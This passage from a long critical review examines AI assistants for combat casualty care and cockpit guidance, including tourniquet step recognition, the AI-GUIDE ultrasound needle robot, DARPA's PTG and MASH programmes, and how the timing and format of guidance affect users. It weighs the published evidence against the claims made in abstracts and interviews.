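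The models score poorly partly because the timing rule is strict, perhaps stricter than an assistant needs. When the required overlap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the recurrent network's mean average precision, a summary of precision and recall across the eight tasks, rises from 0.34 to 0.73. So the models often detect a step but misjudge when it starts or ends. Such detections could be good enough for ticking steps off a list, but they are less useful for interrupting a soldier at the right moment.

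Low recall on steps can produce false warnings about mistakes. If an assistant reported a skipped step whenever the transformer failed to detect a step, then at a recall of 0.27 it would report about six of the eight steps missing from a correctly applied tourniquet. A sensible designer would require stronger evidence before a warning, but the assistant would then miss more steps that really were skipped.

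Other military work shows similar limits. *Temporal Scene Understanding for Real-time DD Form 1380 Support*, a 2026 poster by Whirlow, Austin and colleagues from the company Design Interactive, describes software that drafts the casualty card from medic-worn video. The software tracks a tourniquet through five states, from "no action" to "completed". When the team added data on the position and movement of the medic's hands, accuracy rose from 25.3 to 37.7 per cent, and macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, rose from 18.9 to 24.1 per cent. The poster correctly describes the accuracy gain as a 49 per cent relative increase, but the software was still wrong more often than right.

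That may be tolerable for paperwork, because the medic reviews each entry before accepting it, but it would not be good enough for warnings. The software also treats a soldier's hands stopping as a sign that the tourniquet is secure, but they also stop when he wrongly thinks it is tight.

An older system recorded less, but more of what it recorded was correct. *Vision-Based Treatment Localization with Limited Data* (Powers et al., 2023), a paper on documenting military treatments, reports 100 per cent precision and 62 per cent recall on 23 test videos. In that test, the system made no false entries but missed more than a third of what it should have recorded.

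TIM's results in field care are harder to judge because McGowan and colleagues describe their findings as qualitative and leave the evaluation of their models to a supplement. The team developed TIM on cooking videos and then on field-care recordings that VanVoorst supplied. In an example video of someone applying a chest seal, TIM detected every step correctly. Its recurrent network resembles the one in EgoMAGIC, and the two papers share several authors, so the EgoMAGIC scores are probably a fair guide to how TIM would perform on a tourniquet.

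McGowan and colleagues also suggest that TIM could display the rule to place the band 2 to 3 inches above the wound, so that users reread it and notice their own mistakes. This could well help, but it relies on the user to detect the error.

### Darkness, blood, gloves and blocked views

Battlefield conditions interfere with the first stage, the detection of hands and objects, and therefore with every later stage. In the dark, a black band on a dark uniform has few visible edges, and the camera needs longer exposures, which blur moving hands. McGowan and colleagues warn that their models may not perform as expected when the lighting changes. The HoloLens also has an infrared depth sensor, which supplies its own light and so can work at night, but an enemy with night-vision equipment may see that light.

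Blood changes the colour and texture of the objects the detector has learned to recognise. Soaked gauze can blend into the wound, and a bloodstained strap may no longer resemble the clean ones in the training videos. Gloves likewise change how hands look. Training the detector on videos of bloody equipment and gloved hands should help, provided the videos cover the gloves and lighting that soldiers will have.

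Blocked views are harder to fix with more data. The soldier's hands cover the windlass during the twist, and part of the band is always behind the leg. Castelo and colleagues point out that the camera also covers less than its wearer can see. If the soldier looks up to check for danger while twisting by feel, the camera turns away with his head.

TIM partly solves this problem with a 3D memory that stores each object's position, so the assistant can still point to a pair of scissors after they leave the camera's view. The stored position is only right if the object has not moved. Objects on a table usually stay where they are, but a wounded person moves, and so does any equipment lying on him.

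Nobody has yet shown how much each of these conditions reduces performance. VanVoorst and colleagues varied the light and background in their laboratory videos but report only one set of scores per task. Whirlow and colleagues call their method more robust to blocked views, blur and lighting changes but give only overall scores. *An Empirical Analysis to Determine a Common Augmented Reality or Mixed Reality Solution* (Huff, 2024), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that examines PTG, lists "kind versus unkind environments" for computer vision as a subject for future work.

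### Recognising mistakes in a kitchen

RegulAR provides some of the clearest figures on mistakes, although its tasks are unrelated to combat. Twelve people each made microwave scrambled eggs and a scented candle in a campus kitchen, one task with RegulAR and the other with the baseline. The researchers provoked errors by leaving out some items and supplying misleading substitutes, such as cocoa powder in place of pepper.

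Every five seconds, RegulAR sent a few recent frames and the state of its dependency graph to a multimodal language model, which interprets images as well as text. The model labelled the user's current action and marked it as done correctly or incorrectly. If the graph showed that the action's prerequisites were incomplete, the software reported a skipped step.

Ye and colleagues sort mistakes into four types. An omission is a skipped prerequisite, and a slip is an action that fails to produce its intended result. A modification is an action done differently, such as stirring with a spoon instead of a fork, and an addition is an extra action. The numbers of mistakes caught and missed in the table are calculated from the recall that Ye and colleagues report.

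| Type of mistake | Real mistakes | Caught | Missed | False warnings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 21 | 16 | 5 | 5 | 0.76 |
| Slip | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Modification | 59 | 47 | 12 | 10 | 0.81 |
| Addition | 22 | 20 | 2 | 10 | 0.77 |

The graph helped most in detecting omissions, where the baseline gave 45 false warnings and had an F1 of 0.32. The baseline also lost track of finished steps. It kept telling one participant to add milk that was already in the bowl, and the eggs ended up over-diluted.

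These results are promising but slightly overstate the system's performance. Ye and colleagues did not score error recognition where the software had misidentified the action, which happened in about one observation in ten. There were only seven slips, the type of mistake closest to a loose tourniquet. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the five-second cycle may miss short actions, and the average tourniquet step in EgoMAGIC lasts only four seconds. The camera also cannot directly detect hidden conditions such as temperature.

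RegulAR also estimates how much each mistake matters, and uses the estimate to decide how prominent the warning should be. Part of the estimate is the structural importance of an action:

importance = ½ × (later actions that depend on it / highest such number in the task) + ½ × (distance from the end / longest such distance)

This scoring suits recipes, where an early mistake can ruin everything that follows, but it suits applying a tourniquet badly. If the eight steps form a simple chain, exposing the wound scores 1, while checking the bleeding and pulse scores about 0.3 because only two steps come after it. A medical version would need to give that check extra weight.

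### DARPA's targets and the cooking tests

RegulAR's figures are at about the level that DARPA asked for in 2021. Its announcement set out four demonstrations, each with its own target:

- In the first, the assistant would monitor someone doing one task and warn of mistakes, with an F1 above 0.75 for error recognition.
- In the second, the user would switch between five tasks, and the assistant would need an F1 above 0.75 for recognising both the tasks and the errors.
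- In the third, the assistant would walk users through one of ten tasks that were new to them. The targets were faster completion and user acceptance.
- In the fourth, it would answer questions while monitoring users on up to 50 tasks. The targets were faster work, fewer errors and user acceptance, with no figure for any of them.

The third demonstration has no error target, although its users are beginners, who are the least able to notice their own mistakes. A beginner could apply a tourniquet quickly and be happy with the assistant but leave the band too loose, and the demonstration would still meet its targets. DARPA presumably expected error recognition to carry over from the earlier demonstrations, but the user in those was a member of the government's evaluation team, who could make mistakes on purpose. A real beginner may make different ones.

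MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluated the early prototypes for DARPA. The teams prepared for three kitchen tasks: making pinwheels, brewing pour-over coffee and microwaving a mug cake. Over four weeks, the evaluators did the wrong tasks or made small mistakes in the steps to test whether each system would notice. They also tried the systems in difficult lighting. Marianne DeAngelus, a senior staff member at the laboratory, said that the results on error recognition were mixed, with no single winner and "no one error that every system caught".

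These are old results from early prototypes, and vision models have improved greatly since. DeAngelus concluded that combining approaches might overcome the weaknesses of each. MAGIC, the medical assistant that came out of PTG, combines the three EgoMAGIC models, but VanVoorst and colleagues say only that its results may appear in a future paper.

The laboratory then tested the assistants on military tasks, including applying a tourniquet, fixing a small engine and completing preflight checks on a Black Hawk helicopter. Neither DARPA nor the laboratory appears to have published scores from that round, so there is no public evidence that any PTG assistant reached an F1 of 0.75 on a military task.

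### When mistakes are rare

Even a system that met DARPA's target in a test could perform much worse in normal use. F1 depends on how often users make mistakes, and testers raise that rate when they stage errors.

In a hypothetical staged test of 1,000 steps, users make 300 errors. A system with precision and recall of 0.75 catches 225 errors and misses 75. It also gives 75 false warnings, because a precision of 0.75 means that 225 of its 300 warnings are correct. The users do the other 700 steps correctly, so the system gives false warnings on about 10.7 per cent of correct steps (75 / 700).

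If the people using the same system make only 20 errors per 1,000 steps, it still catches three-quarters of them, or 15. But it also gives false warnings on 10.7 per cent of the 980 correct steps, or about 105, so only 15 of its roughly 120 warnings are right.

| | Staged test | Normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 steps | 300 | 20 |
| Errors caught | 225 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 75 | 5 |
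| False warnings | 75 | 105 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

F1 falls from 0.75 to about 0.21 because there are fewer errors to find and more correct steps to misjudge, even though the system tells correct steps from wrong ones exactly as well as before. With seven false warnings for every real one, users may well start to ignore every warning. To keep an F1 of 0.75 in normal use with the same recall, the system could give only five false warnings per 1,000 steps, about a twentieth as many.

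The same correction applies to RegulAR. Across the four types of mistake in its table, RegulAR caught 88 of 109 errors and gave 26 false warnings, for a combined F1 of about 0.79. About one in five of the 535 observations involved a mistake. At 20 errors per 1,000 observations and the same detection rates, RegulAR would catch about 16 errors and give about 60 false warnings, and its F1 would fall to about 0.33. These estimates are rough because the researchers merged some observations and left others unscored.

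Nobody has published how often soldiers make mistakes when applying tourniquets with an assistant, and the rate will vary with the user. A frightened beginner may make almost as many mistakes as the actors in a staged test, while an experienced medic may make very few. If the false-warning rate is 10.7 per cent per step and the steps are independent, a medic who applies an eight-step tourniquet perfectly still has about a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one false warning.

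## Directing a needle with ultrasound

A tourniquet stops the bleeding, but a medic needs access to a vein to replace the blood already lost. Hernandez Torres, Caldwell and Snider (2024) write in *Evaluation of a Semi-Automated Ultrasound Guidance System for Central Vascular Access* that only a large central vein will do when fluid has to go in fast. Brattain, Pierce and colleagues (2021) report in *AI-Enabled, Ultrasound-Guided Handheld Robotic Device for Femoral Vascular Access* that the femoral vein, a central vein in the groin, is about 2.2 centimetres under the skin on average, next to an artery that partly covers it in 65 per cent of people.

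To place a catheter, a flexible tube, in a vein, a doctor inserts a needle, slides a wire through it, removes the needle and passes the catheter over the wire. Hitting the vein takes the most skill and fails most often. Brattain's team, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Massachusetts General Hospital, built a handheld robot called AI-GUIDE to do that step for people who cannot read an ultrasound image.

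### From probe to puncture

AI-GUIDE weighs 0.64 kilograms and clips onto a commercial ultrasound probe, with a tablet running the software. It works like this:

1. The user places the probe near the crease of the groin and moves it from the outer thigh inward.
2. An object detector, like those that find hands and tools in video, draws boxes around the artery, the vein and any fork in them, up to 30 times a second.
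3. The software traces the vein's outline and takes its centre as the target. If it finds a fork, or the artery blocks the path, the display tells the user to move up or down the leg.
4. A dot on the display moves as the probe moves. It goes from red to yellow as the user gets close, and turns green when the needle is lined up.
5. The user presses a button, and a motor drives in the needle at the angle and depth that the software has calculated.
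6. A light sensor checks the syringe for blood. If there is some, the motor stops and the user pushes the wire through.

For the dot to turn green, the needle's expected position must be within a tenth of the vein's diameter from its centre:

distance from centre < 0.1 × vein diameter

That allows 1 millimetre for a vein 1 centimetre wide, but only half a millimetre if blood loss has shrunk the vein to 5 millimetres.

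A vein wall can also dent inward instead of letting the needle through, which doctors call tenting. The motor therefore pushes the needle past the centre of the vein and stops about a millimetre short of the far wall. If no blood appears, the motor moves the tip back and forth to try again. The whole process takes at most about three seconds for a vein 2 centimetres deep.

The user still decides whether the casualty needs the procedure, which leg to use, when to press the button and whether to try again after a miss. The software will find a vein even in a leg where no needle should go. It also cannot detect whether a wound has torn the large veins in the belly. If it has, fluid given through the leg may leak out before it reaches the heart.

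### What the AI-GUIDE tests found

Brattain and colleagues tested the device on a phantom (a model groin that looks like flesh on ultrasound) and on three anaesthetised pigs. The operators saw only the dot and crosshairs, not the scan.

| Test | Operators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needle into the phantom, 33 trials | 11, from a laboratory administrator to a senior radiologist | All hit the vessel in under a minute |
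| Device lined up over the vein of a live pig, 20 trials | 5, with 0 to 15 years of medical training | Mean of 53 seconds |
| Needle into live pigs at normal blood pressure, 39 attempts | 1 radiologist | 36 succeeded (92 per cent) |
| Needle into live pigs at low blood pressure, 55 attempts | The same radiologist | 43 succeeded (78 per cent) |
| Catheter into a live pig, 6 trials | 1 operator | Mean of 80 seconds |

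The people who used the device on a phantom had only a two-minute spoken introduction, so their result is impressive. In the live pig tests, however, novices only lined the device up over a vein, and a radiologist with seven years' experience inserted the needle. The radiologist could not see the scan, but may well have known how to hold a probe steady and how hard to press.

In one set of tests, the radiologist succeeded on the first attempt in 17 of 22 trials at low blood pressure, and in 21 of 22 when repeat attempts were counted. Medics would presumably try again too, although each miss makes another hole and takes time.

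The study had no group that inserted needles by hand. Brattain and colleagues compare their results with earlier figures from hospitals, where experienced clinicians entered the femoral artery on the first attempt 83 per cent of the time and took 185 seconds on average to place a sheath, a short tube. Those clinicians were treating patients, and their time covers more of the procedure than the 48 seconds AI-GUIDE took to insert a needle into a pig. The comparison supports further testing of the device but does not show that it performs better than a doctor.

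Hernandez Torres and colleagues compared a simpler device, Vu-Path, with the same ultrasound probe without a needle holder. Vu-Path holds the needle in line with the probe and draws its expected path on the scan, but the user has to recognise the vessel. One experienced operator used it on live pigs and succeeded in 83 per cent of insertions. Access was about 1.5 times faster for arteries and 2.3 times faster for veins with Vu-Path. So a good part of the benefit may come from holding the needle in the right place, which needs no AI.

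Later publicity for AI-GUIDE gives higher success rates. *AI-GUIDE*, a poster from AutonomUS, the start-up turning the prototype into a product, reports 95 per cent success in pigs. *Artificial Intelligence−Guided Ultrasound Intervention Device (AI-GUIDE)*, a brochure from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, reports 99 per cent. The 95 per cent matches the 21 first-time successes in 22 trials at normal blood pressure. The 78 per cent in the paper is more relevant to a casualty who has lost a lot of blood.

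### The Army's nerve-block version

The US Army Institute of Surgical Research is working with the laboratory to adapt AI-GUIDE to deliver nerve blocks, injections that numb part of a limb. A soldier whose leg has been numbed can still think and hold a weapon, whereas morphine and ketamine can leave a soldier drowsy and in need of monitoring. Brian Kirkwood, the Army dentist who leads the project, wants people like himself to be able to help when there are too many wounded for the anaesthetists to treat.

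The software outlines the fascia iliaca, a fibrous layer around the femoral nerve, and uses the centre of that area as the target for the needle tip. It does not target the nerve itself because piercing a nerve can damage it permanently. *Deep Learning-Based Tracking of Neurovascular Features Toward Semi-Automated Ultrasound-Guided Peripheral Nerve Blocks* (Gjesteby, Carruthers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Dice score above 0.90 for the outline in 91 per cent of test images. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the software's outline and an expert-guided one, divided by the sum of the two areas.

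They then tried the device on eight live pigs. In 59 of 60 trials, the operator lined it up with the software's chosen point within three minutes, and the average time was 40.5 seconds. Nobody inserted a needle or injected a drug, so the trials did not test whether an injection at that point would have worked.

The conditions also favoured the device. Two people did all 60 trials, and in earlier tests on dead tissue the team had narrowed its operators to the two fastest. In ten trials, the operator switched to a cruder way of choosing the target because the outline was unreliable, and a beginner may not know when to do that. Gjesteby and colleagues' timings also exclude four trials in which the software froze, and these four appear not to be among the 60. If all four counted as failures, the success rate would be 59 out of 64, or 92 per cent.

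The researchers have claimed more in interviews than they have published. Kirkwood told Lagasse (2025), in *USAISR, MIT team up on AI tool for nerve block anesthetics*, that someone with minimal experience could "place a needle for regional anesthesia in under 40 seconds". The 2026 paper supports about 40 seconds for finding the spot. His colleague Jose Salinas said in Task & Purpose's *Army researchers want AI to help soldiers deliver anesthetics in battle* that in animals the device was clearly faster and more accurate than working by hand. The paper has no manual comparison group, and the median of 108 seconds it cites for medical residents doing the block in the usual way includes injecting the anaesthetic.

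Salinas also said that the user "just has to know" how much of the drug to use. Too much local anaesthetic is toxic, and an injection into a blood vessel can kill. Kirkwood suggested to Task & Purpose that the device's user might only place the needle and leave the drug to an emergency medical team. That would be safer, but it requires specialists, and the device is being built because they are absent.

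### From phantoms to patients

No published trial appears to have used AI-GUIDE to insert a needle into a person. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Life Saving Lincoln Laboratory Technology Wins 2026 Excellence Technology Transfer Award* mentions "clinical testing" at Massachusetts General Hospital, but the published insertions there were in pigs. AutonomUS rates its device at level 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, well short of a finished product.

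The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given AI-GUIDE a Breakthrough Device Designation, as Joint Base San Antonio's *Combat casualty care technology receives FDA breakthrough designation for the 'AI-GUIDE'* (2026) reports. The designation speeds up later reviews but does not permit sale. The nerve-block version is at an earlier stage, and its developers told Task & Purpose that they were looking for a commercial partner before seeking FDA authorisation and formal human trials.

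Similar devices have reached patients. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Sensing Technologies for Vascular Access in Hemodialysis* describes a first trial by Thompson and colleagues of ultrasound-guided, power-assisted needles for dialysis. Six of seven first attempts succeeded, with no reported complications. This is encouraging, but the trial was far too small to show that the method is safe. Obvius Robotics (2025) announced the first US patients in a study of its handheld needle robot. Another handheld robot, the Focalist, already has FDA clearance, according to *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology*.

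Studies of people with little ultrasound training mostly cover scanning without a needle. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology* reviews work by Bowness and colleagues on ScanNav, software that colours nerves, vessels and other structures on a live scan. One of their studies examined how non-experts scan with it. In a separate accuracy study, the software missed structures at a rate of 3.0 per cent and falsely marked them at a rate of 3.5 per cent. ASRA's *The Wisconsin Perspective* (2025) reports that the highlighting lowered the perceived risk of needle injury in 62.9 per cent of scans. This figure is based on judgements about images and does not show that fewer patients were hurt.

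Even without a needle, scanning is harder to do on a patient. ThinkSono makes software that guides an operator through scanning leg veins for clots, and a clinician elsewhere reads the recording. According to AuntMinnie's *ThinkSono secures FDA clearance for DVT ultrasound guidance software*, the company reports adequate images in 87.1 per cent of exams, so about one exam in eight fell short although none involved guiding a needle.

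The phantom lacks most of the difficulties of a real patient. Its vessels lie side by side in a fixed place, so users could learn where to go, and their median time fell to 13 seconds by the third trial. In pigs the vessels overlap, and when the software had to find a path that missed the artery, the median time just to position the device was 39 seconds. Without that requirement, everyone finished within 20 seconds. A conscious casualty also moves, and human veins can be up to 4 centimetres deep, about twice the depth in the pigs.

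### Artery for vein, tendon for nerve

In a test on 930 images from one pig, the detector found 89 per cent of the veins, and 94 per cent of its "vein" labels were correct. AI-GUIDE combines several frames, which removes brief mistakes but helps less when an artery looks like a vein for as long as the probe stays in place.

The blood sensor would not detect this error. It senses blood when something blocks its light, and arterial blood does this too, so the display would show success even with the needle in an artery.

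The usual way to tell a vein from an artery is to press down with the probe, because a vein flattens easily while an artery tends to keep its shape. *Ultrasound-Guided Access Reduces Vascular Complications in Patients Undergoing Catheter Ablation* used this compression test before inserting anything. Brattain and colleagues left it out of AI-GUIDE because it adds time and complexity and may mislead when a patient's veins have already collapsed from blood loss. Measuring pressure through the needle would be a useful second check, since arterial pressure is normally much higher than venous pressure, even in shock. If the needle has entered an artery, the reading comes too late to prevent that puncture but in time to prevent the worse injury of putting a catheter into the artery.

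Tendons cause a similar problem for nerve blocks, because a tendon and a nerve can both look like a bright, speckled bundle in cross-section. Sliding the probe along the limb usually distinguishes them, since a tendon merges into muscle while a nerve continues. Software could require that sweep before suggesting a target. Once the needle is in place, a weak electric current should make the muscles served by the nerve twitch. This test is less useful in Kirkwood and Salinas's example of a soldier who has lost a foot to a mine, because a twitching foot is one of the signs that the needle is near the sciatic nerve.

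The femoral version partly avoids the problem by detecting the fascia beside two large vessels. The sciatic nerve is harder to find because it lies deep and has few landmarks nearby. Gjesteby and colleagues' early sciatic detector, trained on only four pigs, scored 0.69 for area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The femoral detector scored 0.92 on live pigs.

### Injury, movement and the green signal

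Blood loss made AI-GUIDE less reliable in pigs, mostly because of tenting, but the pigs' legs were not shattered. In a real casualty, swelling or a pool of clotted blood may push the vessels out of place, and the software was trained on healthy limbs. Unfamiliar tissue can greatly reduce accuracy. The score of Gjesteby and colleagues' detector fell from 0.92 on live pigs to 0.65 on dead ones, which were rare in its training data. Scanning the other leg for comparison could reveal that something looks wrong. The software should also withhold a target when the image differs too much from its training data, though a medic with no other way into a vein may be tempted to keep moving the probe until a target appears.

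A target can move after it has been correctly identified. The initial push is fast, at 45 millimetres a second, but the margin for a vein 1 centimetre wide is only 1 millimetre, and a flinch or a bump in the road could shift the aim by that much. Brattain and colleagues describe movement by the operator as a "non-trivial" risk, and they had to redesign the grip to counter the kick as the needle hits the skin. Software can recheck the target until insertion and cancel if it has shifted. After that, it has to follow the needle. AI-GUIDE's experimental method for confirming the needle on the scan agreed with the blood sensor in all 17 trials at normal pressure, but in only 17 of 23 at low pressure. In the Army version, the needle travels along the plane of the scan instead of across it, which should make it easier to follow.

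These problems make it dangerous to treat green as "safe". On AI-GUIDE, green means the software has detected what it classifies as a vein, detects no other vessel in the way and has the needle lined up. On the nerve-block device, it means the target is in the fascia and at least 1 millimetre from the edge of the artery. Neither signal shows whether the patient and drug were well chosen. The nerve-block signal also does not establish that the needle will miss the nerve, which can be hard to see until there is fluid around it.

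A better display would show what the software has checked, such as "vein lined up", and then prompt the user to do the remaining checks. To give an anaesthetic, the user should draw back on the syringe to look for blood, then inject a little at a time while watching where the drug spreads. The user should also ask the casualty about ringing in the ears or a strange taste, which are early signs of poisoning. Some of these checks require someone who can read the scan, perhaps a clinician over a radio link.

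### MASH and machines that act on their own

AI-GUIDE already moves the needle itself, but only after a person presses the button. DARPA's programme Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage (MASH) would automate much more. DARPA's *Sensor-guided robots could boost lifesaving combat casualty care* (2025) describes robots that would find and stop severe bleeding inside the torso, where tourniquets don't work. According to Tel Aviv University's summary of the call for proposals, the aim is to keep a casualty alive for at least 48 hours without a surgeon.

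Finding and closing a bleed is harder than finding a vein. The femoral vein is in roughly the same place in everyone, but a bleed can be anywhere along the path of the bullet or shrapnel. The person beside the robot could not see the bleed, and would have little basis for stopping the robot if it closed the wrong vessel. A rise in blood pressure might suggest that the bleeding had stopped, but would not show whether the robot had also cut off the blood supply to an organ.

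MASH is at an early stage and has a budget of $32.4 million, according to DARPA's *Medics Autonomously Stopping Hemorrhage*. NextGen Defense reports that the system should be able to locate bleeding on its own by the end of a 24-month first phase starting in summer 2026, and that another 12 months will go to preparing it for possible use. As of early October 2026, DARPA does not appear to have named the teams or published any results.

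DARPA has also asked small companies for robots light enough to deliver by drone. One option listed in Military Times' *DARPA launches search for robot medics to treat battlefield casualties* (2026) is a swarm of robots that would join into a "smart tourniquet" and clamp around a limb. Bidders must meet at least two of four requirements, and in the first phase they can demonstrate their robots in a laboratory or on a manikin.

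## Timing, display and the user's attention

A correct instruction can still cause a mistake, because the user has to take it in while doing something else. Suppose a headset gives the soldier correct instructions for every tourniquet step. If the instruction to twist the rod comes while the soldier is still pulling the band tight, the soldier may start too soon and waste turns taking up slack. If the instruction to pull the band tighter comes after the twisting has begun, the soldier may let go of a rod that was already working. If a reminder to write down the time comes while the soldier is feeling for the clip, the soldier may take a hand off the rod and let it unwind. And if the headset draws its arrow a few centimetres too low on the leg, the soldier may place the band below the wound.

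A spoken instruction can take longer than the step it describes. At about 150 words a minute, "put the band two to three inches above the wound, on bare skin" takes roughly five seconds, while the average tourniquet step in the EgoMAGIC videos lasts four. The assistant also needs time to recognise a step before commenting on it. It therefore has to give long instructions before the step begins and use only a few words during it.

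Whether to interrupt also depends on what the user is doing at that moment. A simple rule is to speak if

chance of a mistake without help × harm from the mistake > cost of interrupting now

Suppose the chance of harm is 0.2 and its severity is 50 on an arbitrary scale, so the expected harm is 10. Interrupting a soldier who is reaching for the tourniquet band might do 2 units of harm, so the assistant should speak. Interrupting while the soldier locks the rod might do 15, so it should wait a second or two until the rod is in its clip. But if the band is below the wound, the harm grows with every second of bleeding, and waiting is worse. A designer would need trials with real users to replace these invented numbers.

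### Speech, text, graphics and touch

Someone applying a tourniquet is using both hands and watching the wound or anyone who might shoot again. Each way of delivering an instruction makes a different demand on that person.

| Format | What it does well | What it costs | Use with a tourniquet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Reaches a user whose hands and eyes are busy | Takes seconds, leaves no record and competes with gunfire, the radio and the casualty | "Tighter, still bleeding" |
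| Text | Holds numbers and conditions that the user may need to reread | Takes the eyes off the work | The conditions for replacing the tourniquet with a dressing |
| Overlaid graphics | Show a place or a direction without technical words | Can hide the wound, and mislead if they are out of line | An outline of the band above the wound |
| Touch, such as a buzz on the wrist | Gives a silent alert that needs neither eyes nor ears | Carries almost no detail and is easy to miss in a shaking vehicle | A signal that a re-check is due |

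Speech is usually best for giving the next step, and text for instructions with conditions. Touch is probably most useful for prompting the user to look or listen, since a vibration cannot convey what is wrong.

The best format also depends on the user and the moment. For *AdaptiveCoPilot*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) consulted three aviation experts before building a cockpit assistant. The experts thought experienced pilots would find repeated visual cues distracting during take-off, when a spoken prompt is often enough. But if a pilot forgot something important, such as raising the landing gear, the experts wanted a sound and a visual cue together.

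### Estimating what the user knows

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Satori* that help adds to the user's mental load when it comes too early, too late or too often. They try to avoid this with an AR assistant that models the user's beliefs, desires and intentions. For the tourniquet, beliefs would include whether the soldier knows where the band is and how the rod works. The desire would be to stop the bleeding, and the intention would be the next action, such as fastening the band. A soldier who knows how the rod works but cannot find the tourniquet needs to be told where it is, and an explanation of how to twist the rod would only get in the way.

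The assistant can't observe knowledge directly, so it has to infer it from behaviour. One method is to start with a probability and update it. Suppose the assistant gives a 50 per cent chance that the soldier knows the next step. Soldiers who know it start promptly 90 per cent of the time, and those who don't start promptly 30 per cent of the time. If this soldier starts promptly, the chance that he knows the step becomes

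(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

If he hesitates, it falls to 0.125 and the assistant should offer help. But he might hesitate because of cold fingers, a slippery strap or a noise behind him. This calculation would not distinguish these causes from ignorance, and explaining the step would not help with any of them.

Li and colleagues tested Satori with 16 people on four everyday tasks. They compared it with guidance prepared by six professional AR designers and delivered through a "Wizard of Oz" system, in which a hidden person does the work that users attribute to the software. Users rated Satori's timing about as highly as that of the designers' version. This is a good result for software that needed no task-specific setup, but the ratings do not show whether the timing prevented mistakes, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest difference.

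### Measuring mental load from blood flow

AdaptiveCoPilot estimates the pilot's mental load with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which tracks blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Sensors on the forehead shine two wavelengths of near-infrared light into the scalp and measure how much comes back. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, absorbs the two wavelengths differently depending on whether it is holding oxygen. For each wavelength,

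change in absorption = (a × change in oxygenated haemoglobin + b × change in deoxygenated haemoglobin) × path length

where a and b are known constants. Two wavelengths give two equations, which the software solves for the two changes.

The system takes ten readings a second and processes them in ten-second windows. Separate classifiers then label the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which brain activity rose with memory load until people reached their capacity, then fell as they exceeded it. A low reading can therefore come from an underloaded or an overloaded pilot, so a simple threshold on brain activity would not work.

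Such a system would be too slow for severe bleeding. Ten seconds covers two or three average tourniquet steps, and blood flow in the brain lags a few seconds behind the neural activity that causes it. Each wearer also has to complete a calibration task first, which is reasonable before a flight but not when treating a wounded comrade.

Microsoft's language model Phi-3 receives the three workload labels, the pilot's current task and where the pilot is looking. It follows 28 rules to choose the format and amount of guidance. An overloaded pilot mainly gets a "ghost hand" that points to the next control, perhaps with a few spoken words. A pilot in the optimal state gets visual cues combined with speech, plus some context. An underloaded pilot gets more detail, and may get text as well.

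Showing a pilot where a switch is, rather than telling them, makes sense in a cockpit because the pilot is already looking for it. The same approach could be wrong for an overloaded soldier who has to watch for the enemy. Giving more text to a user whose measured workload is low is also risky, because that user may already know the job.

### More errors with AdaptiveCoPilot

Wen and colleagues tested the system with eight licensed pilots in a virtual-reality Black Hawk cockpit. Five flew fixed-wing aircraft for recreation, two were fighter pilots and flight instructors, and one flew Black Hawks. Each pilot worked through nine procedures from the preflight checklist under three conditions:

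- In the baseline condition, the pilot had the checklist, plus a sound that signalled errors and a dashboard for correcting them.
- In the random condition, the system also gave prewritten guidance in a randomly chosen format.
- In the adaptive condition, the language model chose the format and adjusted the amount of information.

Both kinds of guidance appeared ten seconds after the last correct action if the pilot had not begun the next one. The experiment therefore tested whether it helps to adapt the form of the guidance, but not its timing.

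The odds ratios in the table are calculated from Wen and colleagues' reported statistical results. A ratio above 1 means the pilot was more likely to be in the optimal state with adaptive guidance.

| Measure | Adaptive against baseline | Adaptive against random |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | About 55 per cent more with adaptive | No significant difference |
| Completion time | No significant difference | No significant difference |
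| Optimal working memory | Odds ratio 2.0 | Odds ratio 4.0 |
| Optimal attention | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Optimal perception | Odds ratio 4.1 | Odds ratio 0.66 |

By the system's own measure, the pilots' working memory was in a better state with adaptive guidance than with the checklist, but they made more errors. Users' comfort may therefore be a poor measure of how well an assistant works. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made pilots complacent. It may also have interrupted pilots who had paused to read the checklist, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

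The abstract and conclusion present the system more favourably than the results support. Both claim faster completion, but the difference from the baseline could easily be chance (p = 0.30), and the discussion section reports no appreciable improvement. The workload results look extremely strong statistically (p < 0.001), but probably because the analysis uses a huge number of brain readings from very few people. Readings taken a tenth of a second apart from one pilot are not independent, and some of the brain data from two of the eight pilots were unusable.

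Random guidance's advantage on perception also suggests that the adaptation did not work as intended. Wen and colleagues found that the language model repeatedly confused problems of attention with problems of perception. Adaptive guidance did better than random guidance on perception when pilots had to enter data, but worse when they had to look at something and confirm it.

The evidence on how novices and experts differ comes only from interviews, for which the researchers added five pilots to the original eight. Two professional Black Hawk pilots said that experienced crews would not use the system in routine operations, though it could help trainees learn where the controls are. One of them wanted it to show only mission-critical information in stressful phases such as combat manoeuvres. Pilots new to the system liked getting the next step when they needed it. One thought that the random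 version's extra background might suit a complete beginner, and another complained that after a mistake the adaptive version did not make clear which step to go back to. Wen and colleagues give no separate error or workload figures for the two groups, so it is still unclear whether novices gain more from the system.

### Seven people in a copilot's seat

OCARINA, a larger set of cockpit recordings from the PTG programme, has the same weakness. Castelo, Rulff and colleagues (2024) analysed it in *HuBar* with a tool that lines up video, movement, gaze, brain readings and errors on one timeline. The data cover seven people and 33 sessions in a physical replica of a UH-60V Black Hawk cockpit, although the paper also mentions 47 completed flights. Three participants had flown before, but none in this type of cockpit. Three others were engineers who had helped develop its software, and the seventh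 was a computer science professor.

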